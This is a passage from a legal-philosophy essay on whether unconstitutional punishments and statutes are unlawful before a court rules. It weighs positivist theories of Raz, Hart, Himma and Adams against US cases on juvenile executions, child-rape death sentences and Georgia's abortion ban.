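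Endicott answers that legality forbids arbitrary government, and that retroactive decisions are not always arbitrary. Each company already owed its customers a duty of care, and a new ruling would upset only the companies' expectation that they could break that duty without having to pay. He accepts that such a ruling would be arbitrary in other circumstances, for example if it made careful manufacturers pay for the bad faith of others.

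Endicott's answer is useful because Hart's reply doesn't fit Montgomery's case well. Hart allowed that the objection might have force where a court changes clearly established law, and Louisiana could say that it relied on a clear statute and a practice that courts accepted for decades. But the state, like the drug companies, already had a relevant duty, in this case under the ban on cruel punishments. Fairness doesn't require protecting the state's expectation that nobody would enforce the ban against a familiar sentence.

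Dworkin's objection is also weak here because the state is the loser when a prisoner wins under a punishment clause. The ruling obliges the state to hold another hearing or to consider a man for parole. It does not send anyone to prison or take anyone's savings, and a state does not plan a life around the law as a person does. People usually object to retroactive criminal law because it harms the accused, but this kind of ruling helps him.

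The ruling can still create problems for other people. Charles Hurt's family might reasonably have thought the case was over, and a court that has to judge a killing from 1963 may find that the witnesses are dead. These are reasons to limit the remedy, but they don't show that the ruling treats the state unfairly. The objection is stronger when a prisoner sues a guard for money, because the guard may have had no fair notice that he was doing wrong.

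If the court rules for the state, then on the exclusive positivist's account it has made new law against the prisoner by deciding that the clause permits his punishment. But he usually had warning, because the statute set the punishment before he committed the crime. He loses a chance at a protection that the law had not yet given him.

### Whether the clause itself forbids cruelty

Adams argues that exclusive positivists such as Raz and Gardner misunderstand what moral words mean and do in law. Gardner admitted that his reading treats moral language in law as "a lawyers' code". Adams objects that if this reading is right, nobody can say that the Eighth Amendment prohibits cruel punishments or that prisoners have a legal right not to suffer them. The Amendment would give judges a power, and would forbid particular punishments only as judges identify them. Adams also rejects inclusive positivism,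 because he thinks it treats limits on statutes as conditions of their existence.

Raz answered that prisoners do have a right, the right to ask a court to use its directed power on their behalf. Adams replies that this turns a right against cruel treatment into a right to a procedure. On Raz's account, Montgomery's right in 1970 was only a right to ask judges to protect him from cruelty, and he would have had the same right if his sentence had been humane.

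Raz said his account was the common view of lawyers, and gave the example of free speech in the United States. Everyone agrees, he wrote, that the Supreme Court has greatly developed the legal protection of speech and that many of its doctrines are recent. On his account, those doctrines can be correct applications of the First Amendment even though they weren't binding before the Court adopted them. Adams thinks the example shows less. Until a court applies the amendment to a statute, the statute keeps its effect and the speaker has no remedy, but a court that applies the amendment correctly may still be applying a prohibition that already existed.

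Adams's most serious challenge to exclusive positivists is a dilemma. They agree that judges must strike down punishments for being cruel, but not for being obscene or unjust in some other way. If the law contains the concept of cruelty, then fully understanding what the law requires takes moral reasoning, which Raz denied. If it doesn't, nothing in the law explains why judges must consider cruelty and not obscenity.

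Adams thinks exclusive positivists were right that morality does not become law when lawmakers use moral words, but that they overreacted to the mistake of thinking it does. A consumer statute can contain the word "unfair" without containing morality, just as English does. Plato's *Republic* is about justice, but its existence is an ordinary historical fact. Adams argues that the Eighth Amendment likewise exists because people enacted it, even though a reader needs moral judgment to tell what it forbids.

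An exclusive positivist can reply by separating the content of a law from the facts to which it applies. If a statute forbids fishing when the river is below a certain level, someone can know what the statute requires without knowing how high the river is today. Likewise, a reader can learn from the sources that judges must strike down cruel punishments, and need moral reasoning only to find out which punishments are cruel. Raz drew a similar line between reasoning about what the law is and reasoning in accordance with it. This seems a good defence of the claim that social facts alone determine what the law is.

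However, the same defence undermines the exclusive positivist's answer about 1970. If the river was too low, the person who fished in it broke the law, even if nobody had measured it. Likewise, if the clause forbids the state to inflict cruel punishments and Montgomery's sentence really was cruel, Louisiana broke the law in 1970, even though no court had ruled on it. An exclusive positivist can either give up the claim that the sentence was not yet unlawful or give up the river analogy and go back to the code.

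Some of Adams's other objections are easier to answer. He asks whether a ruling that itself uses moral words, as rulings often do, becomes only another directed power. Sometimes it does, and the next court then has to make a further judgment. But this doesn't go on forever, because judges also lay down rules that people can apply without making a moral judgment. The rule in *Miller*, for example, depends on the offender's age at the time of the crime and on whether the sentence was automatic.

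Adams also objects that legal practice doesn't separate moral limits from other limits. A court that strikes down a federal tax because only the states may levy it does much the same thing as a court that strikes down a cruel punishment. The courts do act similarly, but Raz's distinction concerns how people find out that a limit applies, and they can often find out who may levy a tax without making a moral judgment.

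It is harder to say which limits are moral. Adams asks whether "propriety" and "good faith" are moral standards, and Raz later widened his thesis so that people must be able to identify law without any evaluative argument. Raz even suggested that a duty to raise social benefits in line with inflation may call for moral judgment, because someone has to choose the best measure of inflation. Adams answers that the choice can have moral consequences without being a moral question. If Raz is right about inflation, much apparently ordinary law is unsettled until an official acts, and a pensioner who received no increase in a year of high inflation might not be able to say that the government had broken the law. Exclusive positivists could avoid this by treating a refusal to pay any increase as a clear breach on any measure, but they would then need to treat plainly cruel punishments as clear breaches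 too, which conflicts with Raz's argument from authority.

Marmor's best argument for keeping the code is that it is never "simply up to us" to decide whether to obey a law that seems unfair. Judges decide that, and only their decisions carry authority. Adams agrees that courts control the remedy and thinks this is why directed powers seem plausible. But a warden's lack of authority to declare a regulation void doesn't show that he has no duty concerning cruelty.

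Raz's defenders can return to his theory of authority, which supports the code even if it is an unnatural reading of the text. Adams answers that if a theory of authority implies that law cannot be as it is, "then the account of authority has to go, not the law". This is a little hasty, since Raz and Adams disagree about how the law is. But ordinary legal language supports Adams, and Raz's own comparison with foreign law shows that a duty can depend on standards outside the law.

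Endicott's test for telling old law from new doesn't depend on either theory. He asks whether the institutions of the legal system had already committed the courts to act on the reasons behind a decision. In Mrs Sorenson's case, no institution had committed the courts to making companies pay by market share, so a ruling in her favour would be new law, though possibly good law. In Montgomery's case, the Constitution had already committed the courts to act against cruelty. If cruelty was the reason for the 2012 ruling, the test suggests that the justices were applying old law. But if the reason was more specifically that youth reduces blame and so rules out automatic life without parole, it is doubtful that American institutions had committed the courts to it by 1970, and the ruling looks much more like new law.

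## What follows when the highest court errs or reverses itself

In 1970 the US Supreme Court had never considered a sentence like Montgomery's. But sometimes the highest court approves a punishment and forbids it years later, so the officials who inflicted it in between had a ruling that allowed it.

### Nineteen executions between two rulings

In June 1989, in *Stanford v. Kentucky* and a Missouri case decided with it, the Court held by five votes to four that the Eighth Amendment allowed states to execute Kevin Stanford, who was 17 when he took part in a murder, and Heath Wilkins, who was 16. States then executed 19 people for crimes committed at 16 or 17, eleven of them in Texas. On 1 March 2005, in *Roper v. Simmons*, the Court held, again by five to four, that the Amendment forbids executing anyone for a crime committed before age 18. Justice Anthony Kennedy joined the majority in 1989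 and wrote the opinion in 2005. About seventy prisoners on death row benefited from the change. Kentucky's governor had already commuted Stanford's sentence in 2003.

Whether the 19 executions were unlawful depends on how one reads the reversal. If *Stanford* was a mistake, all 19 were unlawful, even though the Supreme Court had approved such executions in advance. Much of the reasoning in *Roper* supports this reading. Kennedy wrote that adolescents are less mature, more open to pressure and less settled in character than adults, and this was already true in 1990. But if the standard of cruelty changed between 1989 and 2005, *Stanford* may have been right when the Court decided it, in which case the early executions were lawful and some later ones were not. And if each ruling made the law, all 19 were lawful, and the law changed on 1 March 2005.

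Kennedy wrote that the evidence of a national consensus had changed since 1989. He also criticised *Stanford* itself, saying that the Court should have counted states with no death penalty among those opposed to executing juveniles, and that some of the justices had wrongly refused to judge for themselves whether the punishment was proportionate. He concluded that *Stanford* was "no longer controlling", which leaves it unclear whether the decision had ever been right. Justice Antonin Scalia, who had written *Stanford*, complained in dissent that the majority was saying the Constitution itself had changed in 15 years.

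The justices can be blunter when they think an earlier ruling was wrong from the beginning. In 2003, when the Court struck down a Texas law against gay sex, Kennedy wrote that its 1986 decision upholding such laws "was not correct when it was decided". In 2022 the majority called *Roe v. Wade* (1973) "egregiously wrong from the start" when it ended the constitutional right to abortion. In 2005 Kennedy wrote nothing like this about *Stanford*, which suggests that the majority mostly thought the standard had moved.

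### Dating a change nobody announced

The idea of a moving standard comes from *Trop v. Dulles* (1958). Albert Trop, a US Army private, escaped from a military stockade in Casablanca in 1944 and gave himself up within a day. A court-martial convicted him of desertion, and he lost his citizenship under a federal statute. The Supreme Court held that Congress could not take away his citizenship as a punishment. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote for four justices that the Eighth Amendment draws its meaning from "the evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society", a phrase later majorities adopted. In practice the justices look at what legislatures have enacted and how often juries impose a punishment, then judge for themselves whether it is disproportionate.

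A historian could try to date the change in the standard for juvenile executions from state legislation. In *Stanford* (1989), the majority considered only the 37 states that had a death penalty, and found that 12 of them did not allow the execution of 17-year-old offenders. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, added the places with no death penalty and counted 27 jurisdictions, including the District of Columbia, that did not allow execution for a crime committed before 18. In 2005 the majority used Brennan's method and counted 30 states. So most of the apparent shift from a minority of states to a majority came from a change in how the justices counted. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the 2005 majority, put more weight on the direction of change, since five states had abandoned the practice after *Stanford* and none had restored it.

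Washington ended the juvenile death penalty in 1993, Montana in 1999, Indiana in 2002, and South Dakota and Wyoming in 2004. The last of the 19 executions was Scott Hain's, in Oklahoma in April 2003. If the consensus was complete only when the last two states acted, all 19 executions were lawful. But when the Court refused to reconsider Kevin Stanford's case in October 2002, four justices dissented and called the execution of juvenile offenders "a relic of the past". If they were right about the standard, Hain's execution was unlawful, even though a majority had declined to say so six months earlier.

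Scalia pressed the same difficulty in March 2013, during the argument in *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, a challenge to California's ban on same-sex marriage. He asked Theodore Olson, the lawyer for the couples, whether excluding them from marriage had become unconstitutional in 1791, when the states ratified the Bill of Rights, in 1868, when they ratified the Fourteenth Amendment, or some time after 1972, when the Court dismissed a similar claim. Olson replied by asking when it had become unconstitutional to forbid interracial marriage. Scalia thought that was easy to answer, and said it happened when the country adopted the guarantee of equal protection, in 1868. Pressed again, Olson said the change came when American culture recognised that people do not control their sexual orientation. He said there was "no specific date in time" and called the process "an evolutionary cycle". Scalia asked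 how he was supposed to decide the case if nobody could tell him when the Constitution had changed. The Court disposed of the case on procedural grounds and ruled for same-sex couples in another case in 2015.

Olson's answer is better than it sounded. A sapling becomes a tree even though nobody can name the day it happens. A gradual change in the standard of cruelty could likewise leave earlier executions clearly lawful and later ones clearly unlawful, with some in between that are neither. This resembles Kramer's view that some moral questions have no uniquely correct answer. The drawback is that there is no definite answer about the prisoners executed during the change, who probably include several of the 19.

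Scalia's answer about interracial marriage also committed him, perhaps unintentionally, to the view that conduct can be unlawful even though the highest court would allow it. In 1883 the Court unanimously upheld an Alabama law that punished interracial couples more harshly for adultery, and it did not reject that reasoning until 1964. If the Constitution ruled out bans on interracial marriage from 1868, many states violated it for about a century while the Court's decisions favoured them. Scalia and Olson disagreed about a separate question, whether the meaning of a clause can change.

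### Gray's judges and Hart's scorer

The American jurist John Chipman Gray (1839–1915) denied that a highest court can be wrong about the law in this way. He regarded statutes as mere sources from which judges make law, and wrote, in a passage that Himma quotes, that "in truth all the Law is judge-made law". He liked to cite the eighteenth-century bishop Benjamin Hoadly's remark that whoever has absolute authority to interpret a law is the real lawgiver. On Gray's view, the 19 executions were lawful, and a critic in 1995 could call *Stanford* cruel or unwise but not mistaken about the law.

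Hart replied in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, by comparing a court to the scorer in a game. At first the players keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule. Later they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, and in one sense the score is then whatever the scorer says. But the scoring rule remains the same, and the scorer has a duty to apply it. If he is drunk and records a run when the batsman never moved, the run counts, but he has still made a mistake. The players could agree to let the scorer award whatever he likes, but they would then be playing a different game, which Hart called "scorer's discretion".

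The comparison explains what critics of a ruling are doing. A cricket player who announces the score is applying the same rule as the scorer, but without the power to make the result binding, whereas a player in "scorer's discretion" can only guess what the scorer will say. The lawyers who argued in the 1990s that *Stanford* was wrong were likewise applying the Eighth Amendment to the facts, as the justices had, rather than predicting *Roper*. Hart conceded that calling a supreme court's decision wrong has no effect within the legal system, because nobody's rights or duties change. He also thought that if players tolerate too many bad rulings, they are no longer playing cricket.

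Hart's reply shows that a final court can err, but it does not show that the Court erred in 1989. The drunken scorer's mistake is obvious because the scoring rule has a settled core, and Hart thought such cores supply the standard for correct decisions. In 1989, people seriously disagreed about whether it was cruel to execute someone for a crime committed at 17. Hart thought that courts make law when they decide such disputed cases. He could consistently have said that the Court would be wrong to permit the rack and that it made new law in both *Stanford* and *Roper*.

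Himma adds that Gray surely knew words have settled meanings but doubted that those meanings could bind a judge whom nobody can overrule. A positivist can answer that officials expect judges to follow the settled meaning and criticise those who don't, and that for Hart this is enough for a legal rule binding judges to exist.

### Himma's argument from final authority

Himma accepts that a highest court has legal duties and can breach them. But he denies that a moral standard which the court has the last word on can be a test of what the law is. He writes mainly about whether statutes are law. Applied to punishments, his argument goes like this:

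1. A court has final authority when no other official body can reverse its decision.
2. A court with final authority over cruelty can bind other officials by holding that a punishment is cruel, and it can bind them equally by holding that it is not.
3. Officials treat the decision as establishing the law whichever way it goes, even when they think it is wrong.
4. On Hart's theory, the shared practice of officials determines the tests for law.
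5. The test that officials actually use is therefore the court's decision about cruelty, and not cruelty itself.

His main evidence for the third step is *Roe v. Wade*. Legislators, attorneys general and some justices thought the decision was wrong, yet officials enforced it, and a bar examination candidate could not answer a question on abortion law without it. The Court's reversal in 2022 fits his account, because officials had followed *Roe* for 49 years and many states began enforcing abortion bans as soon as the Court overruled it.

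The argument also does not require the Court to make any actual mistakes. Himma thinks a person's commitment to a rule includes what the person would do in situations that never arise. So if officials would follow a wrong decision about cruelty, their practice already makes the Court's decision the test of what is lawful, even if the Court never decides wrongly.

On this account the 19 executions were lawful, since *Stanford* was the law at the time. But Himma says that American judges have a legal duty to follow the best interpretation of the Constitution, with due regard for precedent. He guesses that other officials would refuse to accept a decision based on a coin toss, or a statute that made it a crime to read the Bible. So if the best interpretation in 1989 condemned these executions, the majority in *Stanford* breached a legal duty, but the officials who carried out the executions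 did not. These conclusions are consistent, just as a football referee who awards a penalty by mistake fails in his duty while the player who scores from it does nothing wrong.

Himma allows an exception if officials follow the Court only because they think the justices are better than other people at detecting cruelty. Cruelty could then still be the test, just as someone who relies on a thermometer is interested in the temperature. He doubts that American officials think this way. Politicians fight over judicial appointments because they expect political commitments to affect the justices' votes, and they accept the rulings mainly because the legal system requires them to.

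He also says that the problem would disappear if morality were only what a society believes. Judges could then settle moral questions with a good opinion poll, and other officials could easily spot a wrong answer and refuse to follow it. The evolving standards test seems close to this view, because the justices count legislatures.

But officials also follow rulings in which the Court has miscounted the jurisdictions that allow a punishment. In *Kennedy v. Louisiana* (2008), the Court held by five to four that a state may not execute someone for raping a child if the child did not die and the offender did not intend the child's death. The majority opinion said that six states allowed the death penalty for this crime and counted the federal government among the jurisdictions that did not. Congress had authorised it in military law two years earlier, but neither the lawyers nor the justices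 had noticed. Louisiana asked for a rehearing. The Court refused, saying that the military law made no difference, and its ruling continued to bind every state.

This suggests that Himma's argument has little to do with morality in particular. A final court can misread a date or miscount votes, and other officials will follow that decision too. If a standard can't be a test of law when a court's mistakes about it are binding, then no constitutional limit that courts enforce can be a test of law, even one that takes no moral judgment to apply. Himma seems willing to accept this. In his summary of American practice, a federal statute is law until the highest court to consider it finds it unconstitutional, whatever kind of limit is at stake. But a theorist who takes this view can't use the argument to show that moral clauses are special. The view also implies that the ban on denying women the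 vote is not a test of law, since the Court might one day misapply it, and that is hard to believe.

### Replies from inclusive positivists

According to Kuiper (2012), in *Understanding Fundamental Secondary Rules and the Inclusive/Exclusive Legal Positivism Debate*, Kramer replied to Himma that a rule of recognition can contain several tests ranked in order. On his account, the Supreme Court's decisions rank above moral tests, but each decision covers only the norm at issue and others relevantly like it. The moral test still determines the law on everything else. As evidence that American officials use such a test, Kramer cites their practice of justifying and criticising decisions by reference to the moral standards in the Constitution.

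Suppose that executing people for crimes committed at 16 or 17 has always been cruel. Texas and South Carolina executed three such offenders in 1985 and 1986, before any ruling on the question. On Kramer's account, those three executions were unlawful, the 19 that followed *Stanford* were lawful, and any execution after *Roper* would have been unlawful again. The law would have changed twice while the cruelty stayed the same, which is strange but to be expected in a system where officials care about cruelty and also follow precedent.

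It also matters for Montgomery. In 1970 no decision of the US Supreme Court covered automatic life sentences for young offenders, so on Kramer's account nothing had displaced the ban on cruelty. The Louisiana Supreme Court had affirmed the sentence, but it did not have final authority on the federal Constitution. An inclusive positivist can therefore accept most of what Himma says about the years after a ruling and still hold that a punishment was unlawful before the ruling.

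Raz had put a similar proposal to Himma as an objection, suggesting that officials might defer to the Court only in hard cases and apply the moral standard directly in easy ones. Himma replied that nobody can divide a moral norm into easy and hard parts. The wrongness of killing implies that it is wrong to kill white people, but a rule against killing only white people would not be a moral norm. Likewise, officials who follow only the uncontroversial part of a ban on cruelty are following a social rule that overlaps with morality, rather than a moral norm.

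The analogy does not fit Kramer's version well. Officials who accept ranked tests still accept the whole ban on cruelty, not a shortened one, along with a separate rule about when to defer. Similarly, a taxpayer can accept both that he owes whatever the tax statute requires and that he must pay what a tribunal orders, without thinking that the tribunal has replaced the statute.

Himma's stronger objection is that an official can't consistently regard both cruelty and the Court's view of cruelty as establishing the law. This is true if both are supposed to settle the same case, but not if one ranks above the other. Before a first ruling, there is no decision for the official to defer to, and Himma relies instead on the habit of treating enacted statutes as law until a court strikes them down. That habit could explain why the Louisiana murder statute was valid in 1969, but it can't settle whether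 prison staff acted lawfully when no statute authorised the treatment, as at Angola.

Kuiper finds Kramer's reply unsatisfactory but agrees that Himma's argument fails. She thinks philosophers have expected the rule of recognition to explain too much. Hart's legal systems also have rules of adjudication, which empower certain people to decide disputes, and rules of change, which empower people to alter the law. An inclusive positivist can use these rules to explain why a mistaken decision binds. On such an account, cruelty could have been a test of law in 1989, and the Court, in misapplying the test, would have used its power to change the law. Kuiper concludes that a legal system with a final court might equally well be inclusive or exclusive. If she is right, we cannot infer from American officials' obedience to the Court whether Montgomery's sentence was already unlawful in 1970.

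### Ehrenberg's banknote

Ehrenberg defends a conclusion close to Himma's in his chapter of the 2024 volume on Waluchow edited by Bustamante and colleagues. He argues from the nature of institutions that officials as a group cannot be wrong about the conditions that are enough to make something law, such as a majority vote in Parliament, because something becomes law by their treating the condition as enough. Other conditions only exclude things from being law, and officials can be wrong about those. For example, a legal system might require God's approval for every law and continue to function even if all its officials were mistaken about what God approves.

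Ehrenberg compares court decisions to the certification of a banknote. A molecule-by-molecule copy of a banknote is counterfeit, even if the highest official in the country takes it for real. But if the head of the central bank formally certifies that the copy meets every requirement, Ehrenberg thinks it is then valid, because certification is sufficient for validity, and a sufficient condition always defeats one that only rules things out. Moral tests only rule things out, whereas court decisions work like certification, since other officials treat a decision as valid until a higher court overturns it. He infers that moral tests guide judges but do not determine what is law. Judges may treat an overturned decision as void from the beginning, but they give it that status retroactively.

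An inclusive positivist can say that a vote in Parliament makes a law valid only if the law also passes the moral test, and that officials who overlook a failure have made an error. Ehrenberg responds that officials in practice treat the vote or the judgment as enough, and that this practice determines whether it is enough. He warns that otherwise every law in a system might turn out to be invalid without any official knowing. Kramer's ranking reduces that danger, because a ruling by the highest court settles the matter for everything it covers.

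Whoever is right in that exchange, the banknote comparison is useful for the years before a first ruling. Until someone certifies it, the copy is an undetected counterfeit. The 19 executions resemble certified notes, because a court had imposed each sentence and *Stanford* permitted them all. The case of a prisoner whom guards left in a dangerous dormitory at Angola in 1975 is different, because no court had certified that treatment. Ehrenberg would probably object that deciding whether something is cruel is a legal judgment, unlike checking a physical fact such as a note's origin. That objection has force when a court is deciding whether a statute is constitutional, but less when nobody disputes that the ban on cruelty is law and the only question is whether the guards' conduct violated it.

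### Florida's challenge to *Kennedy v. Louisiana*

Florida shows how officials can challenge a standing decision they think is wrong. On 1 May 2023 Governor Ron DeSantis signed a statute allowing the death penalty for an adult who rapes a child under 12, if at least eight of twelve jurors recommend it. Legislators knew that *Kennedy v. Louisiana* forbade such sentences, but they declared in the statute that precedent against the punishment was wrong. Supporters hoped that a death sentence would give the Supreme Court an occasion to overrule *Kennedy*. The first defendant for whom prosecutors sought death under the law pleaded guilty in 2024 and received a life sentence. Tennessee passed a similar law that year, and Idaho, Oklahoma and Arkansas followed in 2025. In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the attorney general to seek the overruling of decisions that limit capital punishment.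 As of 2026, the Florida statute remains on the books and *Kennedy* still binds every American court.

Florida's officials behave much as Himma would predict. They are convinced that *Kennedy* is wrong, but they are trying to get the Court to reverse it, which suggests they accept that only the Court or a constitutional amendment can undo it. They also call the decision a mistake, as Hart would expect, though on Gray's view that makes no sense.

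The new statutes are also evidence under the evolving standards test. Only six states allowed this punishment in 2008, and each new law makes it harder to claim a consensus against the practice. Justice Samuel Alito argued in his dissent in *Kennedy* that the low number proved little, because many legislators thought an earlier decision, on the rape of an adult woman, ruled out such laws. A ruling can therefore deter the laws that would show it to be out of date. The Court hasn't always assumed that the standard can only become more lenient, though Warren's phrase about a "maturing society" suggests this. In 1976 it cited new death penalty statutes in at least 35 states as a sign that Americans still accepted executions for murder.

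Suppose a Florida judge sentences a man to death in 2027 for raping a child in 2024, and the Supreme Court overrules *Kennedy* in 2029. If *Kennedy* was mistaken about what is cruel, the sentence was never cruel. The judge would still have acted unlawfully in 2027, because lower courts have a duty to follow the Supreme Court's decisions until the Court itself overrules them. Missouri's highest court disregarded that duty in 2003 when it declined to follow *Stanford* and spared Christopher Simmons, the prisoner in *Roper*. The Supreme Court affirmed the judgment without rebuking the Missouri court, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected in dissent to the lack of a rebuke.

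If American standards had instead become harsher, the timing would matter. The sentence could have been unlawful in 2027 and become permissible while the man was on death row, the reverse of what may have happened to Montgomery. And if rulings make the law, the sentence was unlawful when the judge imposed it, and the state would be relying on a later change in the law to execute him.

If the Court overruled *Kennedy v. Louisiana*, two of its 1977 decisions would bear on whether Florida could execute a man for raping a child in 2024, when *Kennedy* was still in force. In *Marks v. United States*, the Court held that the government could not convict people under a stricter obscenity test than the one the Court's decisions had laid down when they acted. In *Dobbert v. Florida*, it allowed Florida to execute a man for a murder committed under a death penalty statute that the state's courts later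 held invalid, reasoning that the old statute had warned him of the penalty. The man in 2024 could have learned from Florida's statute that it authorized his execution, but he could also have learned from *Kennedy* that the Constitution barred it. *Marks* seems the better guide, since the Court's own decision protected him at the time.

Kramer's ranking of tests gives the same result for a different reason. *Kennedy* has barred the death penalty for child rape since 2008, so while it stands, such a sentence is unlawful even if the punishment is not cruel. Overruling *Kennedy* in 2029 would change the law from then on, but it would not show that the sentence had been lawful all along. An inclusive positivist who leaves out precedent would have to say that the sentence had been lawful, and that the judge's only legal mistake was to ignore *Kennedy*.

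## Whether an unconstitutional law is valid until a court strikes it down

Florida's 2023 statute provides for a death sentence that *Kennedy v. Louisiana* forbids. On one traditional view, such a statute is not law at all, even though it appears in the state's code. In *Marbury v. Madison* (1803), William Marbury asked the US Supreme Court to order the government to deliver his commission as a justice of the peace. He relied on an act of Congress that, as Chief Justice John Marshall read it, let him start his case there, although the Constitution did not allow this. Marshall reasoned that a written constitution would be pointless if ordinary legislation could override it, so "a legislative act contrary to the Constitution is not law". Adams traces the usual image for this view to an 1890 Michigan case, in which the judges gave an unconstitutional statute "no more force or validity than a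 piece of blank paper".

In *Norton v. Shelby County* (1886), the US Supreme Court treated an unconstitutional law as void from the start. Tennessee's legislature had created a board of commissioners to run Shelby County, and the board issued bonds to buy railroad stock. The state's highest court then held that the legislature had no power to create the board. Norton, who owned some of the bonds, sued for payment and argued that the commissioners had at least been officers in fact. Justice Stephen Field answered that an unconstitutional act is "as inoperative as though it had never been passed". The commissioners had therefore never had an office to hold, and the county owed Norton nothing.

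Under this doctrine, if Montgomery's automatic sentence was unconstitutional, no law authorised it in 1969. But the doctrine is hard on people like Norton, who could not easily have known that a public body did not legally exist, and the Court softened it in 1940.

The view that an unconstitutional law is void from the start still fits some of what American courts do. In April 1963 the minister Fred Shuttlesworth led a civil rights march in Birmingham, Alabama, without the permit that a city ordinance required. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction in 1969 and wrote that a person faced with such an unconstitutional licensing law "may ignore it". Yet in 1967 the Court had upheld contempt convictions against Martin Luther King and other ministers who marched that same weekend in defiance of a court order, although the order rested on the same ordinance. So an American may ignore certain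 unconstitutional ordinances, at the risk of conviction if they turn out to be constitutional, but must obey a court order until a higher court reverses it. Anyone who thinks that an unconstitutional law is valid until a court strikes it down has to explain why Shuttlesworth was free to ignore one.

### Kelsen's objection and what Adams makes of it

Kelsen, who helped draft Austria's 1920 constitution and sat on the country's constitutional court, thought the blank-paper view was confused. He equated a norm's validity with its existence, so he considered an "invalid law" a contradiction. If an unconstitutional statute did not exist as law, a court would have nothing to annul. He concluded that such a statute is valid and binds people like any other law unless and until a court annuls it by a special procedure.

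This made it hard for him to explain where the statute gets its validity, since he thought all law gets its validity from higher law. He answered that the constitution must allow the legislature to legislate either by following the constitution's express requirements or by departing from them, and that it merely prefers the first. Adams rejects this as too revisionist, because a ban on cruel punishments is not just a preference for humane ones.

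Adams keeps Kelsen's starting point and explains it with two kinds of rule. Some rules create the power to make law, such as the American rule that a bill becomes law when both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it. Others, including the moral clauses, regulate that power. In an example Adams borrows from Kelsen, a patient in an asylum writes out a "statute", and no court needs to strike it down because nobody with legislative power has acted. Congress, however, can breach the First Amendment because it has the power to legislate, and a court then has to intervene. On this account, a moral clause gives judges a duty to set certain statutes aside but does not take away the legislature's power to make them.

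If that is right, inclusive positivists have misdescribed their best example. They hold that in the United States a statute's validity depends partly on its fairness or humanity. Adams replies that the statute gets its validity from how Congress or a state legislature passed it, and the moral clause determines only whether it ought to remain valid. His evidence includes countries where only one court may strike down statutes. A trial judge there must apply a statute she correctly believes is unconstitutional, and she could hardly have that duty if the statute were already invalid.

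Adams also makes the stronger claim that no legal system could make justice a condition of validity. He argues that laws come into existence through acts of human will, and that whether a legislature has acted is a different question from whether it acted justly. In his view, a system that seems to make justice a condition of validity instead makes injustice a reason for a court to end the law.

The stronger claim is less convincing. An agreement to commit a murder for money is also an act of will, but English and American courts treat the contract as void from the start, and nobody has to go to court to be free of it. Adams could reply that this example concerns rules within a legal system, not the ultimate criteria by which officials recognise its laws. But it isn't obvious why officials couldn't treat statutes the same way, with every judge, warden and clerk disregarding a cruel one without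 waiting for a ruling. Adams's claim that few systems work that way is more convincing.

### Abortion laws that waited for *Dobbs*

Adams supports his account with American cases. Until *Roe v. Wade* (1973), Texas law forbade abortion except to save the mother's life, and people in Texas had to live under that law. If the Supreme Court had decided *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954) differently, school segregation would have remained the law in several states. The obvious explanation in both cases is that the statutes were valid until the Court ruled.

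A critic could answer that both decisions made new law, so the statutes were valid only because they did not yet conflict with any recognised constitutional rule. Adams therefore turns to statutes that plainly contradicted a standing decision. In the years before *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* overruled *Roe* in June 2022, several states banned abortion once a doctor can detect a fetal heartbeat, hoping to provoke a challenge to *Roe*. Courts struck down or blocked these laws, but many took effect after *Dobbs*.

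Georgia's version led to a direct test of the blank-paper doctrine. The legislature passed the law in 2019, and a federal judge blocked it in 2020. A federal appeals court later lifted the block, and the ban took effect about a month after *Dobbs*, according to WABE's *What's next for state's abortion restrictions after Georgia Supreme Court ruling*. Abortion-rights groups and providers then sued in state court. Georgia's constitution makes legislation that violates the state or federal constitution "void", and Georgia's courts had long held that such a statute is void from the day it is enacted. The plaintiffs argued that the ban was void in 2019 because *Roe* was then in force, and that the legislature would have to pass it again. In November 2022 the trial judge agreed.

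In October 2023, Georgia's Supreme Court reversed the trial judge, who had assumed that *Dobbs* changed the Constitution itself. Justice Verda Colvin (2023), in *State of Georgia v. SisterSong Women of Color Reproductive Justice Collective*, answered that a constitution's meaning is fixed when the people ratify it and changes only by amendment. The US Supreme Court has the last word in interpreting that meaning but does not create it. Since nobody had amended the Constitution between 2019 and 2023, a law that complied with it in 2023 had also complied in 2019.

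Justice John Ellington, the only dissenter, wrote that a law void from the start "cannot spring to life" because of a later change in the law, according to Law & Crime. News From The States' *Georgia Supreme Court upholds state's six-week abortion ban* reports that he also said *Dobbs* did not mean *Roe* "had been written in magical disappearing ink". When the case went back for a ruling on other claims, the Fulton County Superior Court (2024) complained that the high court had "abandoned decades of its own precedent".

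The heartbeat laws are weaker evidence for Adams than they seem, because Colvin's account also explains why Georgia's ban took effect without another vote. Adams holds that the ban was valid throughout, and that courts merely stopped officials from enforcing it until the reason for doing so disappeared. Colvin holds that it was valid because it had never violated the Constitution. Colvin also left standing Georgia's rule that a statute that does violate the constitution is void from the start, which Adams denies. So the Georgia litigation counts against the combined view that unconstitutional statutes are void from the start and that the highest court's holdings at the time of enactment determine which statutes are unconstitutional.

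Colvin's reasoning applies to Montgomery. Nobody amended the Eighth Amendment between 1969 and 2012, so if its meaning is fixed, either his sentence already violated it in 1969 or *Miller* was wrong. A judge who accepts evolving standards of decency can avoid that choice, but only by giving up the premise of Georgia's decision.

### Void marriages and voidable ones

Waluchow replies to this argument that "valid" can mean more than one thing. In *Four Concepts of Validity* (2009) he separates several of these meanings and discusses an extreme scepticism about rules, on which judges' decisions determine whether any legal rule is valid. According to Adams, Waluchow holds that constitutional limits are a different kind of validity condition from formal ones. A statute can therefore be valid in the sense that the legislature duly made it and officials will apply it, but invalid in the sense that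 it fails a standard the system's constitution sets for its laws.

Adams makes three objections. First, to be valid is to exist as a legal norm, and a statute exists once it has passed through the required process. Second, a statute that violates constitutional rights continues to apply until a court invalidates it. Third, a court can invalidate only a valid law, just as only a living thing can die.

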